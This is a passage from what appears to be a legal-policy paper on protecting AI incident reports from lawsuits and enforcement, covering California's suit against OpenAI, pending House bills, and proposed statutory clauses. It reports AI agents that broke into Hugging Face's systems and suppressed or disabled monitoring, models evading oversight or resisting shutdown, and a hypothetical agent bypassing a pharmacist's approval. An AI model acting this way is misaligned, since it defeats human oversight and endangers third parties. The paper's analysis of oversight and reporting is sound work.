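Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the breach in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). A coalition of state attorneys general also pressed the company for information (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California sued on November 16.

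The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public-nuisance statute. California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight and in a flawed environment. It seeks court orders changing the company's practices, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the competition law. A waiver of SB 53's penalties would not protect a developer from any of these claims.

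California bases its complaint partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. According to the complaint, OpenAI "recently admitted to the Attorney General's Office" that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint. California also cites OpenAI's statement that it learned of the loss of control from Hugging Face as evidence of poor monitoring. The state uses the company's past warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks to argue that the attack was foreseeable.

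Bonta also cited two later OpenAI publications in the suit, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Either finding would be useful to other developers.

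Arnold and Llerena had predicted that companies that volunteer information would attract more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, made a similar complaint after the suit. He said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem every major lab had identified, and he pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports the company had published since the breach.

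But California also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little. The state says the company answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and would not give details of all the incidents it knew about. The gap between 27 and 80 hurts OpenAI because the company published the smaller number. OpenAI might have been sued even if it had said nothing, since Hugging Face had already announced the attack and knew enough to alert OpenAI. We can't tell from one lawsuit whether candor made OpenAI's position worse overall, but California's law did leave the attorney general free to use the company's admissions.

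Under CIRCIA, a company's answer to CISA's first questions about an unreported cyberattack gets the same protection as a report. OpenAI had no comparable protection when it gave California the higher figure.

### Reports that nobody requires

A developer that wants to warn others about a near miss has to choose a recipient, and its protection depends heavily on the choice.

| Recipient | What could protect the report | What would remain possible |
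|---|---|---|
| A federal agency with no special reporting program | Exemption 4, if the information is commercial and the developer keeps it private | Enforcement, prosecution and discovery |
| Department of Homeland Security | The 2002 infrastructure law, if the report concerns the security of critical infrastructure and carries the required statement | Criminal investigation, and discovery of the underlying records |
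| Another AI developer | A nondisclosure agreement; the 2015 cyber-sharing law for technical signs of an attack | A subpoena to either company |
| A public incident database | Anonymity, if nobody can work out who sent it | Use of the published account by anyone |

Protection depends as much on what a report contains as on who receives it. In the Hugging Face case, the software flaw and the agents' methods of attack are the kind of information the cybersecurity laws protect. OpenAI could have shared them with a rival under the 2015 law, which lasts only as long as Congress keeps renewing it. Those laws are a much worse fit for an explanation of why the agents attacked or why nobody at OpenAI noticed, and for the engineer's account of the dosing error.

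A nondisclosure agreement lets a developer share an account of an incident with a rival without giving up its trade secrets. But the agreement binds only the companies that sign it, and a court can order either company to produce the account. Sharing a lawyer's analysis could waive attorney-client privilege, even under the agreement. Sharing also shows when the developer knew of the incident, which from January could help New York or Illinois prove that the 72-hour reporting period had already begun.

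A developer that publishes an incident report gives up the most protection. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, was meant to become part of a network that companies and governments would also contribute to. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, its founder, McGregor (2026), writes that after eight years this has not happened as hoped. He blames liability, because a company that keeps a written record of harms may be creating evidence for plaintiffs. He cites a March 2026 verdict against Meta and Google over social media addiction, with roughly two thousand other lawsuits awaiting the outcome. McGregor has unusually long experience of asking for such reports, but he does not measure how many companies stay silent for this reason.

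McGregor notes that many companies collect user complaints, bug reports and descriptions of model flaws without calling them incidents, but the label makes no difference in discovery. He also advises companies to have in-house lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to liability. That might protect some of the lawyers' analysis. But an instruction to engineers to block unapproved dose changes looks like an ordinary business document, and Capital One lost its claim to protect even a report that its outside lawyers had commissioned.

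McGregor recommends that governments start with AI security incidents, because officials already know how to collect security data and companies object less. This approach could also use the protections that cybersecurity law already provides. The drawback is that incidents without an intruder, such as an AI agent skipping a pharmacist's approval, would not be covered until a later law.

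## The protections in the AI reporting bills before Congress

Two bills in the House of Representatives would require frontier developers to report AI incidents to the Commerce Department. One would keep a developer's report from being used against it in lawsuits and prosecutions. The other lacks this protection and would let state attorneys general read the reports. Both bills will lapse unless they become law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, though their sponsors could reintroduce them.

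### Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) has the fuller protections. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on June 25 as H.R. 9477. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists it as referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee, with one sponsor and no amendments.

The Commerce Department would first decide which models could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Developers of those models would have to report certain events within seven days of knowing or reasonably believing that one had occurred. The list of events is longer than the states' lists, and most of them would have to be reported even if no one was hurt. The list includes a model's attempts to evade oversight, get around safeguards or resist shutdown. It also includes the discovery of certain capabilities, such as helping people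 build weapons or automating AI research.

A separate clause covers near misses in which the developer's own safeguards played no part. The developer must report if one of the listed events was reasonably likely, would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety, and was avoided only through something like luck or a third party's conduct. The clause does not apply if the developer's own monitoring stops an event at the last moment, even though other developers might want to know how close it came.

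In the hypothetical case, the nurse who caught the tenfold dose is a third party. One wrong dose at one hospital may not be a serious risk to "public safety", which the bill does not define. But the developer might have to report anyway, because the agent got around a safeguard when it bypassed the pharmacist.

The report must contain a "detailed description" and any known "safeguard failure, or other relevant causal or contextual information". The developer must add to it as more facts emerge. The developer could omit the March test from California's short form, but probably not from this report.

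In return, the bill offers protections modeled closely on those in CIRCIA, the federal cyber-reporting law:

- **Public records.** The bill exempts the information from FOIA and from state and local records laws. It cites the paragraph of FOIA that contains Exemption 3, as Congress has required since 2009.
- **Existing privileges.** Submitting a report does not waive attorney-client privilege, work-product protection or trade-secret protection.
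- **Courts.** Nobody may obtain the report in discovery, put it in evidence or "otherwise" use it in a civil, criminal or administrative case against the developer that submitted it.
- **Regulators.** Federal, state and local governments may not use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it.

The bill's bar on criminal cases is clearer than CIRCIA's. Under the bill's independent-source rule, a developer is still liable for an incident if someone can prove the case with information obtained independently of the report.

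### What Moran's bill leaves open

The bar on discovery covers only the report itself and material created "for the sole purpose of preparing or submitting such a report". The dead patient's family could therefore still demand the engineer's two pages, as they could under CIRCIA's similar wording. The bill also leaves state reporting laws in place. If the developer's staff wrote one timeline for both Commerce and Illinois, it would lose its protection because it would have two purposes. The Illinois attorney general would also receive a state report of the same incident, with no limit on its use.

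The bar applies only in cases against the developer that submitted the report. Suppose the family sues the hospital alone and subpoenas the report from the developer. The bill would not block the subpoena, and the family would learn about the March test. If they then sued the developer, they could not use the report, but they might question the engineer about the test. The developer would argue that the question came from the report, so the evidence was not independent. The word "otherwise" supports the developer, but the bill does not specify who must prove where the evidence came from. *Kastigar* puts that burden on the government when it prosecutes someone who testified under immunity.

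Other companies named in a report get no protection either. If the agent ran on a model from a second developer, a plaintiff could use the report against that developer.

The engineer is even worse off. Commerce may share reports with law enforcement, and the limits on their use still apply, but they protect only the developer. A prosecutor could therefore use the report against the engineer. The bill also doesn't ban retaliation. A company could blame an employee by name in a document that nobody may use against the company, which is nearly the opposite of how aviation treats pilots.

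The duty to report on time creates a less obvious problem. The bill lets Commerce use a report to enforce the reporting rules, with a civil penalty of up to $2 million for each day of a continuing violation. Misbehavior in a test is exempt only if three conditions hold: the test was designed to elicit it, the model was not in production, and the behavior does not indicate what the model would do in deployment. After the near miss, Commerce could argue that the March result did indicate what the model would do in deployment, and that the developer should have reported it then. A report 100 days late could in theory bring a penalty of $200 million. The developer could reply that it had no reason to believe this in March, and Commerce would have to consider its good faith. But the sentence about March would still be the main evidence against the developer, so the bill discourages the admission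 that would be most useful to others.

A second broad exception lets federal agencies use a report to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a risk to national security or public safety. This sensibly allows an agency to order a developer to withdraw a dangerous agent. But an agency could also argue that fining the developer prevents risks by deterring others, and the text does not clearly rule out that reading.

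Commerce would have 180 days to set up procedures against unauthorized disclosure, but the bill includes no penalty for an official who leaks. Under the 2002 infrastructure law, leakers face up to a year in prison. Commerce would also have 48 hours to tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs about any report of an imminent or continuing serious risk. FOIA does not apply to Congress, and the bill does not require the recipients to keep these notices secret.

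The protections in Moran's bill cover information submitted "under this section", and that section describes only required reports from designated developers. CIRCIA expressly protects voluntary reports as well. Moran's bill might therefore not protect a developer that voluntarily reported a harmless event, or a hospital or engineer that wrote to Commerce directly.

The bill would have only partly changed California's case against OpenAI. The Hugging Face breach would probably have been reportable, because the agents gained unauthorized access to another company's systems. California could not have used OpenAI's report to Commerce. But OpenAI gave its higher count of such incidents directly to the state's attorney general, and the bill would not protect an admission made to a state investigator.

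Supporters mostly defend the duty to report. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, an announcement from the congressman's office, quotes Mark Beall of the advocacy group AI Policy Network, who argues that the government needs "a reliable window" into dangerous capabilities and that the bill provides one "without dictating how companies innovate". The announcement mentions protection for sensitive information but not the bar on lawsuits and enforcement, which is the larger concession to developers.

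Daniel Ho of Stanford gave another reason for incident reporting when he discussed testing before release. He wanted the government and the public to "learn about the technology as it evolves", according to Biometric Update's *bill before congress would push federal oversight into frontier ai*. Moran's bill does little to help the public learn, because it does not require Commerce to publish summaries or warn other developers.

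### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, lead the other House bill, H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and no action since July 23, when the House referred it to two committees. AI bills have generally moved slowly. By mid-September, 11 had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

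The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the states' four categories of critical safety incident but drops the requirement of death or injury for stolen or altered model weights and for loss of control. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach. The hospital near miss might also qualify, but the bill, like California's law, does not define loss of control.

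A developer would have 72 hours to report a qualifying event to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and could face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day the report was late. On the form, the developer would give the date, the reason the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The Under Secretary could add questions by regulation, including one about causes.

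The bill would let developers and members of the public submit reports "confidentially", and would require the Under Secretary to limit access to staff with a specific need to know. But any state attorney general could opt in to receive the reports and then sue to collect the penalties. The bill does not bar an attorney general from using a report in a different lawsuit, such as one for unfair competition.

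The bill has no FOIA exemption for incident reports, which developers file under section 4. Section 5, which deals with outside audits, exempts only the "assessment reports, summaries, and supporting materials" that the Under Secretary receives under that section. If a journalist requested an incident report, Commerce would probably have to rely on Exemption 4 to withhold it. The promise of a confidential channel would help, but the exemption might still not cover the admission about the March test.

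Even the exemption for audits may be flawed, because it cites FOIA as a whole instead of the paragraph that contains Exemption 3. A court might still find Congress's intention clear enough, but citing that paragraph as well would remove the doubt.

The bill also creates no privilege for incident reports, no bar on discovery and no use restriction. Like California's law, it has no clause preserving existing privileges.

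Only the auditors would get immunity. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess how they manage catastrophic risk. If a catastrophe occurred, victims could sue the organization only with clear and convincing evidence that its willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The developer that reported the incident would have no comparable protection.

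A report can also bring more scrutiny to the developer that files it. After a critical safety incident, the Under Secretary may order one of the largest developers to undergo an extra audit. Developers normally have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each audit report. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but they may not redact a finding merely because it would help a plaintiff. Commerce could also use an incident report to justify suspending a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. That power is reasonable, and most protected reporting systems allow something like it. Unlike in those systems, the developer here gets no promise about penalties or lawsuits in exchange for reporting.

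### Replacing the state laws

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers to report incidents. The sponsors intend this to cover existing laws, although the word "new" could be read to exclude them. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

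This would leave developers' reports less protected from public records requests than they are now. All three state laws exempt incident reports from such requests, but the exemptions would do little once developers stopped filing under those laws. Commerce would hold the reports instead, with no specific exemption. A state attorney general's copy would come under that state's records law, and California's exemption covers only reports sent to its Office of Emergency Services.

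Developers would still face lawsuits because Section 9 preserves laws that apply to everyone. For example, California could sue a company under the state's competition law, as it has sued OpenAI, and cite the federal report as evidence.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June. That draft included protections for whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the FRONTIER Act has none. An engineer in California could probably still rely on the state's whistleblower laws, because whistleblowing is not among the subjects on which section 9 of the Act displaces state law. The draft would have displaced state laws for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), whereas section 9 has no end date.

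Obernolte argues that the bill would give developers clear rules and require "timely reporting of serious safety incidents", quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). One national form would spare developers from filing in several states, and the broader definition would cover events that state law does not.

LawAI, a legal research group, called the June draft the best federal attempt so far but thought it overrode too much state law and gave federal agencies too little power. Some in the industry objected to the audits and the data that developers would have to share, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The industry objection is partly about confidentiality, and Congress could address some of it by adding the protections for reports that Moran's bill already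 contains, without weakening the duty to report.

### The defense program and Anthropic's draft

A House subcommittee proposed a separate reporting program for the Defense Department in May 2026, as part of the annual defense bill, H.R. 8800. The program would cover any event in which an AI system causes unintended harm, could foreseeably cause it, or operates outside approved limits (Brown, Joe and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*). If a military hospital had used the agent, the tenfold dose would qualify. Service members, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors could all make protected disclosures.

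The protection is limited. A person who reports in good faith would not face adverse contract action "on the basis of that report alone", but if the report led officials to the agent's test logs, they could apparently end the developer's contract because of those logs. Brown and colleagues, lawyers at a firm that advises contractors, warn that this may offer less security than contractors hope for. They also think the definitions are so broad that companies may hesitate to show the department unfinished models.

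By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the defense bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed its own, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The reporting program may have changed since the May draft. Of the bills containing these proposals, the defense bill is the most likely to become law, because Congress passes one nearly every year.

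Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on October 16. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would displace state laws on incident reporting and require outside evaluators to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Stanciuc does not describe any privilege or use restriction for a developer's own reports, so it is unclear how the draft would treat the engineer's account.

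The debate over Anthropic's draft has been about other matters. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) prefers the FRONTIER Act because Anthropic's draft lets evaluators certify themselves and requires Commerce to persuade a court before blocking a model. But Hashim credits the draft with better provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. Anthropic has said it will revise the draft's wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

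The table compares the protections in the two House bills and the defense program. The last column is based on Brown and colleagues' account of the May draft.

| | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act | Defense program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 7 days | 72 hours; 24 for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None described |
| Near misses | Some, if the developer's safeguards did not prevent the harm | No separate category, but three of the four categories require no harm | Yes, if harm was foreseeable |
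| FOIA exemption for incident reports | Yes | No; audit material only | Procedures to protect sensitive information |
| State records laws | Overridden | Not overridden | None described |
| Existing privileges preserved | Yes | No | None described |
| Bar on discovery and evidence | Yes, in cases against the reporting developer | No | None described |
| Limit on use by regulators | Yes, with exceptions for preventing risks and enforcing the reporting duty | No | No adverse contract action based on the report alone |
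| Limit on use by prosecutors | Yes, for the developer only | No | None described |
| Protection for the engineer | No | No | Protected disclosure, with limits |
| Stated penalty for officials who leak | No | No | None described |
| State reporting duties | Remain | Displaced | None described |
| Maximum penalty for failing to report | $2 million a day | $1 million a day | None described |

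## Drafting the protections for an AI reporting law

Congress has not passed a federal AI reporting law, so drafters have no existing program to amend. The White House's framework for overseeing advanced models has no process for companies to report real-world incidents publicly, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Researchers, advocates and companies have published several proposals, but most cover what developers should report in more detail than who may use the reports.

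### What others have proposed

*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a voluntary reporting hub at NIST, the federal standards agency. NIST works closely with companies but does not regulate them, so its role would resemble NASA's in aviation. Contributors could hide their identities from everyone except the hub's staff. Those that let the hub share redacted versions of their reports would get fuller access to other contributors' reports. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, Robusto's memo for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the same hub and asks Congress to guarantee confidentiality by statute.

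Both proposals would protect employees from retaliation, but neither includes a privilege, a bar on discovery or a use restriction. Croxton and colleagues suggest that staff might share incidents with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, while taking unspecified steps to "minimize retribution" against companies that reported them voluntarily. They also expect reporting to earn companies favor with enforcement agencies, which looks optimistic given California's suit against OpenAI.

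Wei and Heim, who studied reporting in nine industries, treat the legal questions more seriously but don't answer them. They advise legislators to decide in advance what liability attaches to a report, whether plaintiffs can obtain it, and how antitrust law applies. They cite a survey in which 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the law protected reports from legal discovery. They also doubt that aviation's model suits AI, because developers guard technical details from competitors and their staff have almost no unions to help run a joint program. NASA runs a similar system for railroads, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined.

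LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests that European regulators could shield reporting companies from sanctions, as in aviation, or at least treat them as acting in good faith. For California, however, LawAI recommends compulsory reports of near misses and new powers to compel records and testimony, with no matching limit on enforcement or lawsuits. AI-4-H (2026), a little-known group, proposes requiring companies to report near misses every quarter in return for a privilege and a safe harbor from enforcement.

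More than 120 organizations, including Nvidia and Cisco, have proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Members would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days and preserve evidence such as prompts and records of the agent's actions. SAFE has no formal safe harbor, and a private body could not create one that binds a court. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) states that the exchange would respect existing legal obligations, which include subpoenas. An Nvidia executive told Axios there had been "very little pushback", but no member had yet filed a report that a plaintiff wanted to obtain.

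*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that thorough documentation and transparency reduce the liability of responsible developers. That is plausible for a company whose records show careful testing, but it does little to reassure the engineer in the hypothetical case, whose records show a failed test followed by a release on schedule.

### Who is protected

A useful law has to protect both companies and individuals. Moran's bill, which PolicyRisk says gained a Democratic co-sponsor, George Whitesides of California, in August, protects only the company and leaves the engineer exposed. If a law protected only individuals, the developer, which holds the logs and employs the lawyers, would have a strong reason to discourage any report that exposes it to a lawsuit.

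The ban on retaliation against employees should reflect how AI companies pay them. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. They want Congress to name the clawback of equity as a form of retaliation. They would also make it illegal merely to impose a silencing agreement, as a securities rule already does, because employees often obey agreements that no court would enforce. The size of the penalty also matters, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that California fines an employer $10,000 for each act of retaliation, but up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53.

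Outside researchers find many flaws, but a developer can close their accounts. The Federation of American Scientists has warned that leading companies' terms of service prohibit safety research and threaten researchers with bans or legal action. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) offers legal wording that developers can adopt to protect good-faith research. A statute could apply such wording to every developer, including those that would not adopt it voluntarily. The risk is that someone who breaks into a system will later claim it was research. The law can limit that risk by protecting the act of reporting and leaving the rules on hacking unchanged.

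### Compulsory and voluntary reports

In the industries that Wei and Heim studied, the law usually compels reports of serious harm and leaves near misses to voluntary systems. They find a consensus that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss. Near misses also provide most of the information, since they are up to 300 times as common as harmful events, according to one estimate Wei and Heim cite.

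An AI reporting law would work better if it protected the developer's explanation but not the basic facts, whether or not the law required the report. If it protected only voluntary reports, a developer would have to work out which sentences it was obliged to write. If it protected everything in a compulsory report, the state could not use facts it could have demanded anyway. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and a thorough report later when an urgent filing would interfere with the response. The notice could also contain the unprotected facts, and the later report the protected explanation.

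Equal treatment also gives companies less reason to argue about definitions. Wei and Heim recount that when federal rules were unclear about which defect documents carmakers had to hand over, carmakers denied that defects existed or that the defects affected safety. One of them later recalled vehicles for the problem it had denied.

The sanction waiver, however, should probably apply only to near misses. After a death, the public will expect the regulator to be able to fine the developer, even if it can't use the developer's explanation to do so.

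### A review with two purposes

Engineers would review the tenfold dose even without a reporting law, because they have to fix the agent, so a sole-purpose test would not protect their review. But if a company can protect anything by filing it in a safety system, it will be tempted to file records that plaintiffs could otherwise obtain. Congress faced this problem with road safety and took eight years to find wording that worked.

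A federal program pays for repairs to dangerous roads, but state and local governments must first survey their roads and identify the hazards. States feared that plaintiffs would use the surveys to prove that officials had known about a bad intersection. In 1987 Congress prohibited courts from admitting data "compiled" for the program as evidence. Some state courts ruled that plaintiffs could still obtain the data in discovery, so in 1991 Congress barred discovery as well. Courts also disagreed about whether the law covered raw data that an agency had gathered from elsewhere, and in 1995 Congress added "or collected" after "compiled".

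In July 1996 Clementina Guillen-Alejandre died in a car accident at an intersection in Pierce County, Washington. The county had applied for federal money to improve that intersection and failed to get it. Its second application succeeded three weeks after the accident. When her family asked for the intersection's accident records, the county refused to release them.

In *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), the Supreme Court considered three readings of the statute. The county argued that once the public works department obtained a copy of a sheriff's accident report for its application, the report was protected no matter who held it. The family argued that the statute protected only documents the department had created for the program. The Court unanimously adopted the federal government's reading, which protected the department's copy but not the sheriff's original. Justice Thomas found no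 sign that Congress meant to make plaintiffs worse off than if the program had never existed.

The Court's principle is a good starting point for an AI law. Without a reporting law, the dead patient's family could get the agent's logs, the staff's messages and the March test results, so a reporting law shouldn't take those away. But the principle needs two adjustments. First, the Court distinguished between two government offices, but an AI developer holds both the original and the copy, so the statute has to distinguish between documents instead. Second, the engineers would have written some kind of review even without the law, so a strict version of the principle would let plaintiffs obtain it. Legislators who want frank reviews have to protect them expressly and accept that plaintiffs will lose some evidence they could otherwise have obtained.

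The law could protect any analysis written after the event, however the developer uses it internally, provided the developer registers it promptly and submits it. Requiring submission would prevent developers from keeping a privileged analysis to themselves, as some hospitals can. Protecting only material written after the event would keep the March test results out of the protected file.

### Binding other courts

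Washington's supreme court had held that Congress lacked the power to impose the 1995 amendment on state courts. The US Supreme Court disagreed in *Guillen*, because the Constitution lets Congress regulate interstate commerce, including the roads that carry it. Congress could reasonably believe that protecting the surveys would lead to more diligent data collection, franker discussion and safer roads, and the Court did not require proof that this had happened.

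Congress could probably protect AI safety reports on the same basis, since developers sell their models across state lines. But *Guillen* left open the family's argument that the Tenth Amendment, which reserves powers to the states, prevents Congress from setting evidence rules for state claims in state courts. The Supreme Court declined to decide this because the state court had not addressed it. In *Lochner's Legacy for Modern Federalism*, Baker criticizes the ruling and examines Congress's power to attach conditions to federal grants. That power would help little here, because developers would not be reporting in exchange for grants. A careful drafter would therefore include findings on how AI incidents affect interstate commerce and specify that the protections apply in state courts.

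A state law can't protect reports as fully as a federal one. If California made safety reports privileged, its own courts would have to respect the privilege, but federal courts wouldn't in cases based on federal law. Hospitals lost protection for their peer-review records this way in *Virmani* and *Adkins*. A court in another state might also apply its own rules. California can at least reduce duplicate reporting. According to the text on Counsel Stack, SB 53 lets the state's emergency office designate an equivalent or stricter federal reporting law, which developers can then follow instead.

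American statutes don't bind foreign courts, which generally apply their own law of privilege. This is already a problem because, according to LawAI, OpenAI also reported the Hugging Face breach to the European AI Office. Congress could stop American courts from ordering a developer to produce its European report. It could also forbid American agencies to share reports with foreign authorities that don't promise equivalent limits. But an engineer whose account may go to several countries should assume that the weakest protection applies.

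### What regulators may do, and what forfeits protection

A regulator that learns of a dangerous agent has to be able to act. The law should list the actions the regulator may take, such as warning hospitals, ordering a correction or suspending the agent, and explicitly exclude penalties, rather than make a broad exception for preventing risks as Moran's bill does.

A harder question is whether a regulator may use other evidence that a report leads it to. Allowing this would leave the protection with little value, but forbidding it could make officials lose a good case because one of them had read the report. The law could largely solve this by having one office receive the explanations, while enforcement staff see only the unprotected facts and whatever they obtain through their own demands. LawAI wants California to be able to examine a developer's systems with outside experts and to make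 developers keep evidence for five years. A regulator with those powers would have less need for the developer's own admissions.

Gross negligence, which Europe uses in aviation and AI-4-H proposes for AI, is a more sensible limit than the FAA's "inadvertent" standard. But a finding of gross negligence should end only the sanction waiver, not the privilege. Otherwise, an engineer could lose the privilege because of what the report admitted, and would have to judge whether the team had been grossly negligent before deciding how frank to be. Only deliberate falsification or concealment should end every protection.

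Prosecutors should be free to use evidence other than the safety reports. That freedom may become more important for AI companies, because LawAI wants prosecutors to test whether the federal hacking statute covers developers whose agents break into other systems, and wants Congress to extend the statute to reckless conduct.

### Recipients, leaks and expiry

A public agency without enforcement powers, such as NIST, is probably the best recipient for the reports. A regulator can act on them quickly but may deter people from reporting, while an industry body may attract companies but can't offer legal protection. NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, which would impose the penalties under both House bills, so the statute would have to prevent NIST from passing explanations to the department's enforcement staff. The railroad program shows that a trusted recipient does not guarantee participation.

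In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot who once reported himself to NASA, criticizes SAFE for having no comparable public institution. He wants "reports confidential, lessons public", and would not let the company involved decide alone whether a lesson is safe to publish. A CircleID reader raised a good objection to the comparison with aviation. Air traffic controllers can see a plane without a report from its pilot, but outsiders often know nothing about an AI failure until the developer discloses it. A developer that expects to go undetected gains little from a sanction waiver, which is a reason to protect employees and customers who report independently.

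Officials who leak reports should face a penalty, as they do under the 2002 infrastructure law. But a criminal penalty might silence officials who see their agency ignoring a hazard, as FAA inspectors did at Southwest, so the law should let them go to an inspector general or a congressional committee. A leaked report should also stay privileged, as it does under the Patient Safety Act's rule.

A mandatory review after five years would avoid lapses like those of the 2015 cyber-sharing act. Whatever Congress then decides, it should not remove protection from reports already filed.

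### Illustrative clauses

The following clauses are illustrations in plain words. A real bill would need definitions and much more precise drafting.

1. **Coverage.** These protections apply to any developer, customer, employee, contractor or outside researcher who reports an AI incident or near miss in good faith, whether or not the law requires the report.
2. **Fact sheet.** A developer that reports must also file an unprotected statement of the date, the system, the actual or possible harm, the correction, and the dates of earlier tests of the same function. It must keep the underlying records for five years.
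3. **Privilege.** No person may obtain a submitted report in discovery or by subpoena, or use it in any federal or state proceeding. The same applies to an analysis written after the event, if the developer registers it within 10 days of writing and submits it within 30.
4. **Ordinary records.** Logs, messages, test results and other operating records stay open to lawful demands, even if someone attaches a copy to a report. Submitting a report does not waive any existing privilege.
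5. **Regulators.** An agency may use a report to issue a warning, order a correction or suspend a system. It may not use a report, or evidence found through one, to impose a penalty. The agency must prove that its evidence came from another source.
6. **Sanction waiver.** No agency may penalize the conduct behind a promptly reported near miss unless that conduct was criminal or grossly negligent.
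7. **Forfeiture.** Anyone who knowingly falsifies or conceals a material fact in a report or fact sheet loses these protections.
8. **Retaliation.** No company may dismiss a person, cancel their equity, cut off their research access or impose a silencing agreement because of a report.
9. **Public records.** Reports and registered analyses are exempt under 5 U.S.C. 552(b)(3) and under state and local records laws. The receiving agency must publish anonymized lessons and figures on its own response times.
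10. **Leaks.** An official who knowingly discloses a report without authority commits an offense. Disclosure to an inspector general or a congressional committee is lawful. A leaked report stays protected.
11. **Review.** Congress must review this law after five years. No later change removes protection from a report already filed.

The fact sheet is the most debatable of these. Listing earlier tests by date helps a plaintiff find evidence, which could discourage some developers from reporting. Without the list, though, the family might never learn of the March test.

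### The near miss, document by document

Suppose these clauses are in force when the nurse catches the tenfold dose. The engineer writes the two-page review the next morning, and the developer registers it that day. Within a week, the developer files a fact sheet and a fuller report with NIST, changes the agent so that it cannot skip the pharmacist, and sends patch notes to its customers. Eight months later a patient dies at a hospital that has not installed the update. The family sues the developer, and a regulator, a prosecutor and a journalist all want the documents.

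| Document | Regulator | Plaintiff | Prosecutor | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's logs, including the March test | Yes, by its own demand | Yes, under a protective order | Yes, by subpoena | Probably not |
| Staff chat messages | Yes, by its own demand | Yes | Yes, by subpoena | Only if someone files them in open court |
| The engineer's two-page review | Only to correct the fault | No | No | No |
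| The report submitted to NIST | Only to correct the fault | No | No | No |
| The fact sheet | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, through FOIA |
| The patch notes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably, from a customer or the court file |

The logs are the most revealing and most sensitive record. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, can help explain an incident, but that public reports leave it out. The logs here would also contain other patients' prescriptions. A judge could let the family's experts read them under a protective order, and the regulator could withhold its copy from the journalist on grounds of medical privacy and trade secrets.

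The family would probably begin with the fact sheet, which lists a test in March. They could demand the test log, see that the agent skipped an approval step, and question the engineer about it under oath. They could also search the chat messages for the decision to release. But because of the privilege, they could not read the engineer's sentence admitting that the team saw the problem and decided not to delay. If nobody discussed that decision in writing and the witnesses claim to have forgotten it, the family might fail to prove it.

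The patch notes predate the death, so Rule 407 does not exclude them, and the family can use them to prove what the developer knew. But the notes also help the developer by showing that it warned the hospital, which may have to explain why it had not installed the update.

The regulator can't fine the developer for the near miss unless the release decision was grossly negligent. It can still investigate the death and impose a penalty based on the logs and messages. Months earlier, NIST could have warned the regulator that other hospitals were still running the old version, and the regulator could have ordered the developer to disable that version until they updated, which might have saved the patient.

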